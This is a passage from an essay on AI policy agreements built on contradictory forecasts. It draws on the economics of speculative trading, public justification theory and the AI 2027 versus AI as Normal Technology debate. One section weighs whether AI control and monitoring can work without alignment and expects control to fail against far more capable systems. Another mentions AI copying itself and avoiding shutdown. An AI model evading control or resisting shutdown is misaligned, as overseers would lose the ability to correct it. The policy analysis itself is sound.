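If they have heard each other's forecasts for years and still disagree, at least one of the conditions must be false. They may have started with different probabilities, which the standard theory of rational choice allows. They may also distrust each other's figures, since the campaigner could gain by exaggerating the danger and the firm by playing it down. The minister would then learn more by asking each for evidence than for another estimate.

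### The record of AI forecasts

AI forecasters often study the same test results and trends, so their errors may not be independent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and were only slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September.

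Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

An earlier forecasting tournament shows why combining the forecasts of different groups may not help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on predictions that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 percent and the experts 8.6 percent, so no average of the two could exceed 8.6 percent. One surprise is weak evidence,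 but across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. Even so, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Pooling forecasts reduces errors that differ between people, but not errors they share.

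In one survey, the questionnaire may have caused part of an error that respondents shared. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right. But they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given everyone an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a correct starting figure would have raised the forecast to $19.2 billion at most.

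Some people did expect faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assess AI 2027, a scenario they helped write. They found that progress on measurable indicators was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario had predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

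The range of expert opinion therefore depends heavily on which experts one asks, and a range of group averages can miss outcomes that some individuals foresaw. This weakens the case for considering only mixtures of the parties' own beliefs, which is all the belief-neutral criterion normally considers. A minister who relies on a few groups should also check whether her decision would still be sound under forecasts somewhat above and below their range.

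Estimates of long-term danger may not share the bias in forecasts of AI progress. Todd's comparison mainly covers what AI can do and how much its makers earn, and more capable AI need not be more dangerous if safeguards also improve. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. Even if the campaigner had predicted recent AI progress better than the firm, that would give the minister little reason to move her estimate of D towards 0.7.

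## Why respect the agreement even if someone must be wrong?

People may be entitled to act on an agreement even when it is poor evidence that they are right. Adults bet on horses and start companies that their friends expect to fail, and a better forecast doesn't usually give an official the right to stop them. Laws bind everyone even when their supporters contradict one another. To defend the campaigner and the firm, it may therefore be enough to show that they are free to want the policy, or that the right people have voted for it, without showing that it is wise.

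### Consenting adults

The lawyer Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed an agency that would vet new financial products and approve those that people were likely to use more for insurance than for gambling. They argued that two people who bet on the price of oil cannot both gain, and that the bet makes both their incomes less predictable. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, replied with three challenges.

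The first argument is philosophical. Suppose two investors both know that they are trading only because their beliefs differ, and the trade harms nobody else. They understand that no single forecast would justify the trade for both of them, but they still want to make it. Duffie asks what would entitle society to stop them. Rational people can hold different beliefs, and economists normally consider it a strong point in a trade's favour that both sides want it.

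Duffie also considers a harder case, in which society thinks it knows which investor is wrong. Someone who believes that a market is in a bubble generally has to sell to people who don't. If officials stopped every trade in which they thought one side was mistaken, they would have to decide for themselves whether there was a bubble, and the sceptics might have nobody they could legally sell to. Duffie is more open to intervention when gambling is an addiction with a demonstrable neurological cause. He has never entered a casino, but he doesn't think his own distaste for gambling would justify a ban.

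Duffie's second challenge is that we may not be able to separate beliefs from tastes by looking at choices alone, since caring more about money in some states of the world can have the same effect as thinking those states more likely. Suppose a person's tastes were slightly different, in a way that no difference in belief could reproduce exactly. Their choices would hardly change, but a rule against belief-based trades would no longer apply to them. Duffie asks what could justify such a sudden change in policy.

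The problem affects the exclusive-licence case. The firm would make the same choices if it shared the campaigner's forecast of 0.7 for dangerous AI (state D) but gave roughly one forty-fourth as much weight to what happened to it there, perhaps because its owners planned to sell their shares at the first sign of trouble. Its loss from licences in D would then be about 0.14 instead of 6. Both parties would then expect to gain under a shared belief of 0.7, and the scheme would pass No-Betting-Pareto. For evidence beyond the firm's choices, the minister can ask for its forecasts, compare them with what it tells investors, and find out whether the owners really could sell in time.

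Duffie's third challenge is about enforcement, because an inspector who sees only the trades cannot tell speculation from insurance. Suppose one trader expects a share to be worth $100 and another expects $90. In the standard model he uses, and with a suitable degree of caution, the pessimist makes exactly the same trades as someone who expects $100 but already owns one share and wants to reduce the risk.

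American regulators already face a version of this problem. The Volcker rule forbids banks to speculate but lets them hedge risks and act as market makers, which means buying from clients who want to sell at once and holding the shares until another buyer appears. If a client sells because she expects the price to fall, must the regulator stop the bank from buying unless the bank agrees with her? On an anonymous exchange, where an algorithm matches orders from many investors, nobody may know who is trading with whom. A minister has an easier job because she is considering only a few public proposals and can question their supporters.

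A more important difference is that Duffie assumes the trade harms no third parties. He says the Pareto principle gives no guidance when a trade would harm others, for example by destabilising financial markets. Exclusive licences would shut out companies that never agreed to them, and people who had no part in the agreement would pay the prices and face the dangers.

Respect for liberty also leads to a different result when the agreement is about a law. It means letting Ann and Bill bet on oil, but in the licence case it means leaving the market open. Duffie's argument would protect a private contract in which the firm let the campaigner's inspectors into its laboratories in return for a public endorsement, but it doesn't justify the two of them keeping a third company out by law.

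### A theorem in favour of leaving people alone

Suppose that a regulator could separate beliefs from tastes after all. Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, prove that she may still be unable to use the distinction consistently. Their regulator knows what people own, what they believe and how they feel about risk, but has no information of her own about which state is likelier. They propose three conditions for deciding which trades to authorise:

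- Unanimity: she authorises any trade that all its participants want if they all hold the same belief.
- Merge-proofness: if she authorises several unrelated trades, each among people who share a belief, she also authorises them when they arrive together as one package.
- Independence of irrelevant trade: if she authorises a package of two unrelated trades, she also authorises either trade without the other.

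The only policy that satisfies all three is to authorise every trade that its participants want. The proof is easiest to follow if we add two people, Cai and Djal, to the example of Ann and Bill's bet on the price of oil. Ann and Bill don't mind risk, but Cai and Djal do, and Cai and Djal would each be almost destitute in one of the two states.

| Person | Probability of expensive oil | Money at the start (oil expensive, oil cheap) | Change (oil expensive, oil cheap) |
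|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2/3 | $1, $1 | +$1, −$1 |
| Cai | 2/3 | $2, $0.10 | −$1, +$1 |
| Bill | 1/3 | $1, $1 | −$1, +$1 |
| Djal | 1/3 | $0.10, $2 | +$1, −$1 |

Ann and Cai share a belief and both want to trade, because Cai escapes destitution and Ann expects a profit. Unanimity therefore requires the regulator to authorise their trade. She authorises Bill and Djal's trade for the same reason, and merge-proofness requires her to authorise the two together. But everyone would end up with the same money if Ann had traded with Bill and Cai with Djal, so the two trades together are equivalent to a bet between Ann and Bill plus an insurance contract between Cai and Djal. Independence then requires her to authorise the bet even if Cai and Djal don't trade.

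The general proof adds a hypothetical partner for each participant in a trade, who has the same belief but wants to take the other side, usually because he would otherwise have almost nothing in some state. A participant whose holdings don't change needs two extra people, who trade with each other. The regulator authorises these small trades separately and then together. The original trades cancel out across the participants, so their partners' trades do too. She can therefore split the package into the original trade and one among the partners. Independence then lets her drop the partners' trade and keep the original. The result still holds if the theorem is limited to trades that people would make at market prices.

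Anyone who wants to keep a test for spurious agreement must reject at least one of the conditions. No-Betting-Pareto and the stricter test by Gayer and colleagues both violate merge-proofness. Each pair's trade passes alone, but the two trades combined fail because no shared belief would let both Ann and Bill gain. Crès and Tvede add that if a regulator applied such a test to a whole market, a single pair like Bill and Djal could block any number of trades between people like Ann and Cai.

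They expect merge-proofness to be the condition critics dispute, and they give an example that counts against it. Two people can each take a pink pill or refuse it. The same choice would save both of them and the other would kill them, but they disagree about which is which. If one of them tells the regulator what he intends to do, she can only wish him luck. If both tell her, she knows that one of them is about to die.

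This certainty may matter less than it seems to. If the regulator had thought each person was as likely to be right as wrong, she would already have expected one death on average. After hearing both plans, she is sure there will be one death, but she still doesn't know whom to stop. Crès and Tvede compare the case to religion. No single probability that God exists would justify both a believer's observance and an atheist's lack of it, but we don't think a government may therefore interfere with either. Crès and Tvede fear that coercion on such grounds would become very intrusive.

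Independence is at least as doubtful. In the package of four, Ann takes on a risk that Cai badly needs to lose, whereas Ann and Bill's bet alone creates a risk without relieving anyone of one. The belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues treats the two cases differently. With equal weights, the package raises total utility by about 1.7 whichever state is real, and all of that gain comes from Cai and Djal. The bet alone adds nothing, so a planner who wants an increase would accept the package and refuse the bet. Crès and Tvede confirm that the criterion can violate both independence and merge-proofness. It can also violate unanimity if the planner uses a fixed list of reasonable beliefs that leaves out the one the participants share.

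A regulator could try to avoid laissez-faire by judging trades one at a time. She would ban Ann's bet with Bill but allow Ann to reach the same position by trading with Cai. Crès and Tvede object that people would waste effort looking for partners who make a bet look acceptable. They prove that if her verdict on each trade depends only on what people hold before and after it, the three conditions again imply laissez-faire.

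The theorem is a serious obstacle to banning private bets, but it has little bearing on legislation. A bill binds everyone at once, so two bills are rarely as unrelated as two private trades. Independence is also implausible for a legislative package, because people may accept one part only in exchange for another.

### What citizens decide and what they prefer

Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. Democratic sovereignty requires citizens to make the law themselves or appoint legislators who answer to them. It concerns what people decide, while the Pareto principle concerns what they prefer, so a unanimous election that depends on strategic votes is legitimate even though the Pareto principle doesn't apply to it.

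A parliament could therefore have every right to enact exclusive licences, whatever its members believed about AI. Mongin thinks spurious agreement probably creates a problem for democratic sovereignty, but not one that calls the principle into question. He considers spurious majorities the more realistic form of the problem, and a familiar one in Western democracies. Suppose 30 members of a parliament of 100 share the campaigner's views, 30 share the firm's, and 40 oppose licences. The scheme passes by 60 to 40. Few people would say the law was void, even though each half of the majority thinks the other half is wrong about the crucial fact.

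The minister's letters of support have no such authority, because the campaigner and the firm have not won an election and their agreement is not a decision by the people the law would bind. Mongin (2008), in *Le libéralisme, deus ex machina de l’économie du bien-être*, also did not accept that liberal philosophy could rescue the economists' principle, and criticised Wolfelsperger's attempt to justify Paretian welfare economics in that way.

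### Different reasons for the same law

Many political philosophers think a law needs more than majority support, because the state must be able to justify coercion to each person by that person's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the principle that a coercive law is justified in a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient if something counts in its favour and nothing defeats it.

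John Rawls, the best-known advocate of this idea, began by observing that people who reason freely will go on disagreeing about fundamental values. He wanted citizens to work out a political conception of justice from reasons they share. Each would then find support for it in their own religion or philosophy. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, such as the one on endangered species, work on a smaller scale. Sunstein suggests that they play a large part in democratic discussion as well as in law.

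Rawls's successors disagree about whether people must share the same reasons. Consensus theorists such as Jonathan Quong say they must. Convergence theorists such as Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier allow each person a different reason, which may be religious. Vallier defends convergence in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (2010), but *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* describes it as still a minority position.

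There are intermediate views too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three standards that a reason might have to meet. A reason is intelligible if others can see that it is justified for the person who holds it, by that person's own standards. It is accessible if it is justified for that person by standards everyone shares. It is shareable if everyone can regard it as justified for every member of the public. A believer's appeal to scripture may be intelligible to an atheist without being accessible or shareable.

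The campaigner's and the firm's forecasts could both be accessible, since each might rest on published test results and ordinary statistical reasoning, and be a defensible reading of incomplete evidence. But the campaigner's reason for wanting licences is not shareable, because the firm would oppose them if it accepted the campaigner's forecast. Pre-release approval has the same problem to a lesser degree. The reason for incident reporting is easier to share, because both parties can accept that companies should learn from one another's failures.

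### Do these arguments cover contradictory forecasts?

Philosophers developed most of this theory for disputes about values. In *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, Kappel (2017) observes that political philosophy has paid almost no attention to what legitimacy requires when people disagree about a crucial fact. This may be because factual beliefs seem less central to a person's identity than religious or moral convictions, so overriding them seems less disrespectful.

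*Why the Facts Matter to Public Justification* rejects this difference in treatment as an ad hoc attempt to save the ideal of public justification from widespread disagreement. It argues that if disputes about values bear on legitimacy, so do disputes about facts. Since people will rarely agree on all the relevant facts, it concludes that we should stop treating public justification as a requirement for legitimacy, and that good politics will often mean enforcing laws while factual disputes continue. On this view, the minister doesn't need the firm's agreement to act, so even if the firm agrees, its agreement isn't what gives her the right to act.

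A convergence theorist can keep the ideal and still treat facts differently from values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a factual claim that evidence falsifies cannot justify a principle. Theorists on both sides also idealise the public by asking what people would have reason to accept if they were better informed and reasoned better. How much they idealise makes a large difference to the three proposals.

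| What the parties know | Exclusive licences | Pre-release approval | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they know now | Both gain | Both gain | Both gain |
| Enough to settle on a shared probability of 0.4 for D | Campaigner loses 1.6, firm gains 0.6 | Campaigner gains 1, firm gains 2 | Campaigner gains 3.8, firm gains 3.2 |
| Which state is real | One party loses | One party loses | Both gain |

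The standard in the last row is too strict. Someone who knew his house would never burn down would have no reason to insure it, but insurance is still sensible for people who don't know. The first row's standard is too weak if the parties have evidence they haven't shown each other. The middle row's is reasonable when sharing evidence would bring their forecasts together, and approval meets it as long as the forecasts settle between 0.3 and 0.6. The forecasts might stay apart, though, because rational people can start from different probabilities. In that case, a convergence theorist could accept even the licences as justified to both parties.

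Agreement between people with different values can also last longer than agreement between people with conflicting forecasts. Someone who protects a species out of duty and someone who hopes it will yield a medicine can keep supporting the law indefinitely, and both may be right. The campaigner and the firm cannot both be right about D, so one of them will probably lose its reason for supporting licences within a decade. We can tell them this and still respect the reasons they have now.

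Even the most permissive convergence theory requires every member of the public to have a sufficient reason to accept the policy. A company that wants to build advanced AI but would not get a licence may have no such reason, even if the campaigner and the firm sincerely agree.

### Setting disagreements aside in AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in 2021. They worried about a division between people working on existing harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people working on the dangers of much more capable systems. The two groups tended to differ over how much uncertainty they would tolerate, what they accepted as evidence, and whether anyone could yet write useful rules for future technology. Stix and Maas thought these differences were often exaggerated and that a divided community would have less influence on governments.

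Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when the underlying disagreement appears relatively intractable and there is an urgent need to deal with shared practical problems. A disagreement is intractable if nothing is likely to settle it soon, or if people lack the time to argue it through. Stix and Maas extend the idea from values to facts by explicitly including scientific uncertainty, especially where nobody knows how to get the information that would resolve it.

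The dispute over D could easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to apply, because people who disagree about the danger may also disagree about the urgency. The campaigner thinks time is short, while the firm sees no emergency. Stix and Maas acknowledge that others could contest their proposal's assumption about urgency, but expect most people in AI policy to share it.

They support their case with three episodes from the history of technology:

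- In nanotechnology, internal disputes came to a head in a public debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003. The debate left the public with a caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas see a missed opportunity to engage politicians in developing the technology responsibly.
- In 1975, biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards. Their openness encouraged public interest and informed discussion among policymakers.
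- After early attempts to control nuclear weapons had failed, technical and social scientists joined in opposing defences against ballistic missiles. They kept a high level of agreement on concrete goals and built links with policymakers and Soviet scientists, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Three chosen cases can't show how often unity succeeds. They are also weak evidence about groups whose members make contradictory forecasts, because two of the groups shared more than a policy. The opponents of missile defence were spreading a common understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked, and the biologists at Asilomar shared a concern about new infectious diseases.

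Most of the policies that Stix and Maas suggest don't need contradictory forecasts either. They propose cooperation on norms for publishing risky research, on military AI, on disinformation, and on technology that manipulates people's perceptions and choices. One person may oppose AI-generated disinformation because it harms voters now, and another because a confused society will handle future dangers badly, and both could be right. Stix and Maas also favour rules that don't assume further advances in AI but won't become obsolete if they come. Such rules resemble incident reporting, which benefits both parties in D and in N.

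They concede that an agreement may be brittle if it leaves the underlying dispute unexamined, because neither side knows in advance which new question will break it. They also concede that people may settle too early on policy X when further discussion would have led them all to prefer policy Y. They regard such an agreement as a stopgap and think deeper debate is necessary in the long run.

The choice between approval and reporting illustrates this last risk. The firm now prefers approval and the campaigner prefers reporting, but both will accept approval if the minister offers nothing else. If the firm and the campaigner first talked and settled on a probability of 0.4, both would prefer reporting. An early agreement on approval could end their conversation before they discover this.

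Stix and Maas also warn against agreeing on words alone. Everyone can endorse "responsible AI development" while disagreeing about what it requires, and such an agreement may discourage debate without producing a policy. They recommend specific commitments, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Being specific would also help in the version of incident reporting where the parties make different assumptions about whether the public body will name companies, because writing the answer into the bill would show at once whether both still wanted it.

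### Reasons, rights and stability

An agreement might give the minister a reason to think a policy is good, a right to enact it, or a reason to expect it to last. One doesn't guarantee the others.

If Mongin's argument from reasons is sound, the agreement gives the minister no reason to think well of licences. She can still have grounds for approval, because she can combine what the parties tell her about their gains with her own forecast. If she puts the probability of D between 0.3 and 0.6, she can conclude that, on her forecast, both parties would gain on average. Outside that range, she would think one of them was making a mistake.

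Her right to enact a policy comes from the parliament and the constitution, so it doesn't depend on letters of support or opposition. If parliament voted for incident reporting against the firm's wishes, the law would be as legitimate as if the firm had asked for it. Those who accept the public justification principle will also ask what reasons everyone bound by the law has to accept it, including the companies and customers who sent no letters.

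An agreement's stability depends on what the parties learn. Suppose researchers publish a finding twice as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. The campaigner's probability of D would fall from 0.7 to about 0.54, just low enough to end support for licences. The campaigner would stop supporting approval only after a finding more than five times as likely in a safe world. The firm would abandon licences only after a finding about 16 times as likely in a dangerous world. No finding about D would turn either party against reporting.

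Rawls hoped that an overlapping consensus would be more durable than a truce, which each side keeps only while the balance of power lasts. The agreement on licences is closer to a truce, but the law might last much longer than the agreement. If AI proved safe, the campaigner would want to repeal the law, but the firm would have a protected market and the money to fight repeal.

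## Does actual agreement on AI policy rest on contradictory forecasts?

The best-documented agreement on AI policy between people with opposed forecasts doesn't depend on contradictory beliefs. Its supporters disagree about how fast AI will change the world, but nearly everything they recommend together would help no matter which side is right. Broader coalitions are harder to judge because their members seldom explain what they expect a policy to do.

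### How far apart are the forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert forecast it for 2050 and the median superforecaster for 2047. Someone who held the median expert's views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5).

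On the same assumption, experts typically gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. That range shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with one another. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

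The panel also rated how much AI will matter by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be the technology of a century, like electricity, and another 35 percent to the two higher levels, which are comparable to agriculture or the rise of humans. The average forecast therefore gives substantial weight to both a gradual and a radical future, but the same average could come from two groups of experts, each confident in a different future.

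Forecasts of catastrophe differ much more. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The worried group, all experts in the field, began with a median of 25 percent and ended at 20 percent. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The figures predate today's AI systems, and they don't measure how common either view is, because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

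Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes that included large falls in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

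The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They could expect the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A coalition that depended on contradictory forecasts about extinction by 2100 could therefore last a very long time before events broke it up, whereas the campaigner and the firm in the exclusive-licence case will find out within a decade which of them was wrong.

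People with very different forecasts can still want the same policy for compatible reasons. Suppose a safeguard does 1 unit of harm if no catastrophe is coming and B units of good if one is. If the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent, the safeguard is worth having when B is above 4. At 0.12 percent, B has to be above about 832. If B is 1,000, both groups want the safeguard, and either would still want it after adopting the other's forecast. One of the sceptics made much the same point, arguing that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25 percent chance.

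Surveys like these measure only one of the two conditions for spurious unanimity. The other is that supporters have opposed stakes, so that some lose in the future that others are counting on. We have to look at particular policies to see whether that condition holds.

### One list of policies from two opposed camps

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should think of AI as we think of electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be large but gradual. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people.

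*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what members of both teams agree on. It grew out of a workshop that July, where several of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They still disagreed sharply about the long run. Kokotajlo's median date for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

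The two sides don't attach numbers to their recommendations, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on the reasons they give.

| Recommendation | If AI soon surpasses people | If AI changes the world gradually | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, independent audits and safety reports | Outsiders can see dangerous developments in time to respond | Regulators and researchers learn which safeguards work | Both sides, in either future |
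| Technical expertise in government | Officials can recognise a sudden change | Officials can judge models and organise defences | Both sides, in either future |
| A watch for rapid AI improvement in secret | Early warning of the main danger | Useful information at modest cost | Both sides, in either future |
| No autonomous control of critical systems by current AI | A misaligned system has less power to do harm | An unreliable system causes fewer accidents | Both sides, in either future |
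| Research on alignment and on control | A better chance of surviving the transition | Fewer failures in ordinary use | Both sides, in either future |
| Spreading AI through the economy | Early benefits, then dependence on systems that may be dangerous | Growth, experience and better defences | Both sides, if rapid change is unlikely enough |

Five of the six actions resemble the incident-reporting case, in which both parties gain whether or not AI becomes dangerous. The sixth resembles pre-release approval, which not every forecast supports, though people could share one that does. None resembles exclusive licences. This is unsurprising because the two sides already knew each other's forecasts and were looking for actions that make sense in any future. We can't infer from their list how often spurious agreements occur elsewhere.

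Several of these agreements are also narrower than they look. Both sides want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during and after training, but they don't say what should happen after a bad result. If a regulator could then block the release, the policy would resemble the approval case. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue against such limits in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning defences throughout society against the misuse of AI. They are much less wary of voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

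So an agreement on audits may last only until somebody drafts the next clause. The agreement is incomplete but real, because both sides would gain from the audits themselves, just as the campaigner and the firm gain from incident reports. The problem would arise if each side supported a vague bill because it was sure the missing clause would go its way.

### Can control work without alignment?

The two sides differ most in the beliefs behind their recommendations on research. Alignment means training an AI system to behave in line with human values and expectations. Control means limiting the harm the system can do even if that training fails, for instance by monitoring it and restricting what it can access. Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved, that society shouldn't rely on it as the only defence, and that researchers should work on both alignment and control.

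Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI 2027 team about whether control could be enough without alignment. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write there that controlling AI without aligning it is possible, doesn't seem "particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. But the team expects control to fail against a system much more capable than its overseers. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has to worry about whether its own employees are working for the enemy even if its computer security is excellent.

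One side therefore wants control research because control may suffice, and the other wants it because control won't suffice for long. These reasons contradict each other, but either side could adopt the other's view and still want the research funded, because it is directly useful if control suffices and provides extra time if control works only for a while.

The split would matter if a government could fund only one of the two programmes, or if a law defined when control was good enough. Suppose a bill allowed companies to release any model that met a strict standard of control, with no test of alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor might well accept it, but the AI 2027 team could accept it only for weak systems. The two sides would then disagree openly, which is less dangerous for a minister than an agreement that only looks sound.

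Both sides also say that *current* AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Although the AI 2027 team is more afraid of AI, it adds in a footnote that it may make sense to hand over important responsibilities later, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI will remain part of what people do. A temporary rule therefore suits both sides, but a permanent one might not.

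### Where the forecast decides

Spreading AI through the economy is the one recommendation that could turn out to be harmful rather than beneficial. Both sides say it brings immediate benefits, teaches people about AI's strengths and weaknesses, and helps defenders against threats such as cyberattacks, but that they don't want to push AI into everything as fast as possible.

Suppose, for illustration, that wider use of AI is worth +3 if change is gradual and −10 if AI soon surpasses people, because governments and armies would by then depend on systems they can't trust. The expected gain is positive as long as the probability of rapid change is below 3/13, or about 0.23. At a probability of 0.1 it is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, and at 0.5 it is −3.5. Two people with these stakes can both support wider use if they both think rapid change is unlikely in the period the policy covers, however much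 they disagree about the more distant future.

It also matters who adopts AI. The AI Futures Project thinks AI laboratories, governments and armed forces will determine the outcome, and that adoption inside the laboratories will power an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in capability driven by AI's own research. The two sides' agreement is much more convincing for an AI tool in a dentist's office than for one in a weapons laboratory, though both count as diffusion.

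Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to using any probability here. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes and disputes, they argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no proper foundation, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war face the same difficulty and that people still have to act on them. The dispute matters for diffusion and limits on releases, whose value depends on how likely rapid change is, but not for policies that help in either future.

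They also warn that a middle position between the two views may be inconsistent, because each view is a connected account of how technology changes society. This doesn't rule out a test that looks for a shared belief, because the shared belief can be a probability for each account. A person can give one account a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8 without blending them, just as a doctor can be unsure which of two diseases a patient has.

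### The shared forecasts a year later

Some of the joint essay's forecasts have fared poorly in 2026, but two have held up so far. The two sides expected that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and Todd's figure of 94 percent on FrontierMath by September 2026 fits that expectation. They also expected people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029, and in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan could point to average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 percent.

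Their joint forecast about science looks much worse. They wrote that in early 2029 AI systems would probably not be able to discover new science independently. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes later AI results in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems produced a computer-checked proof that appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and others have since verified the proof.

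In mathematics, the forecast has either already failed or come so close to failing, with more than two years to go, that no policy should depend on it. Its defenders can still point to the word "independently", since a human mathematician took part in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. They can also argue that mathematics needs no laboratory, and that sciences which depend on slow experiments will take longer. Narayanan and Kapoor have always stressed limits of that kind.

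The two sides had also agreed that before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) questions the estimate. METR has close ties to the industry, Anthropic commissioned the report, and Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

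On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation founded on a very different view, that human and organisational change will set the pace more than AI's capabilities will.

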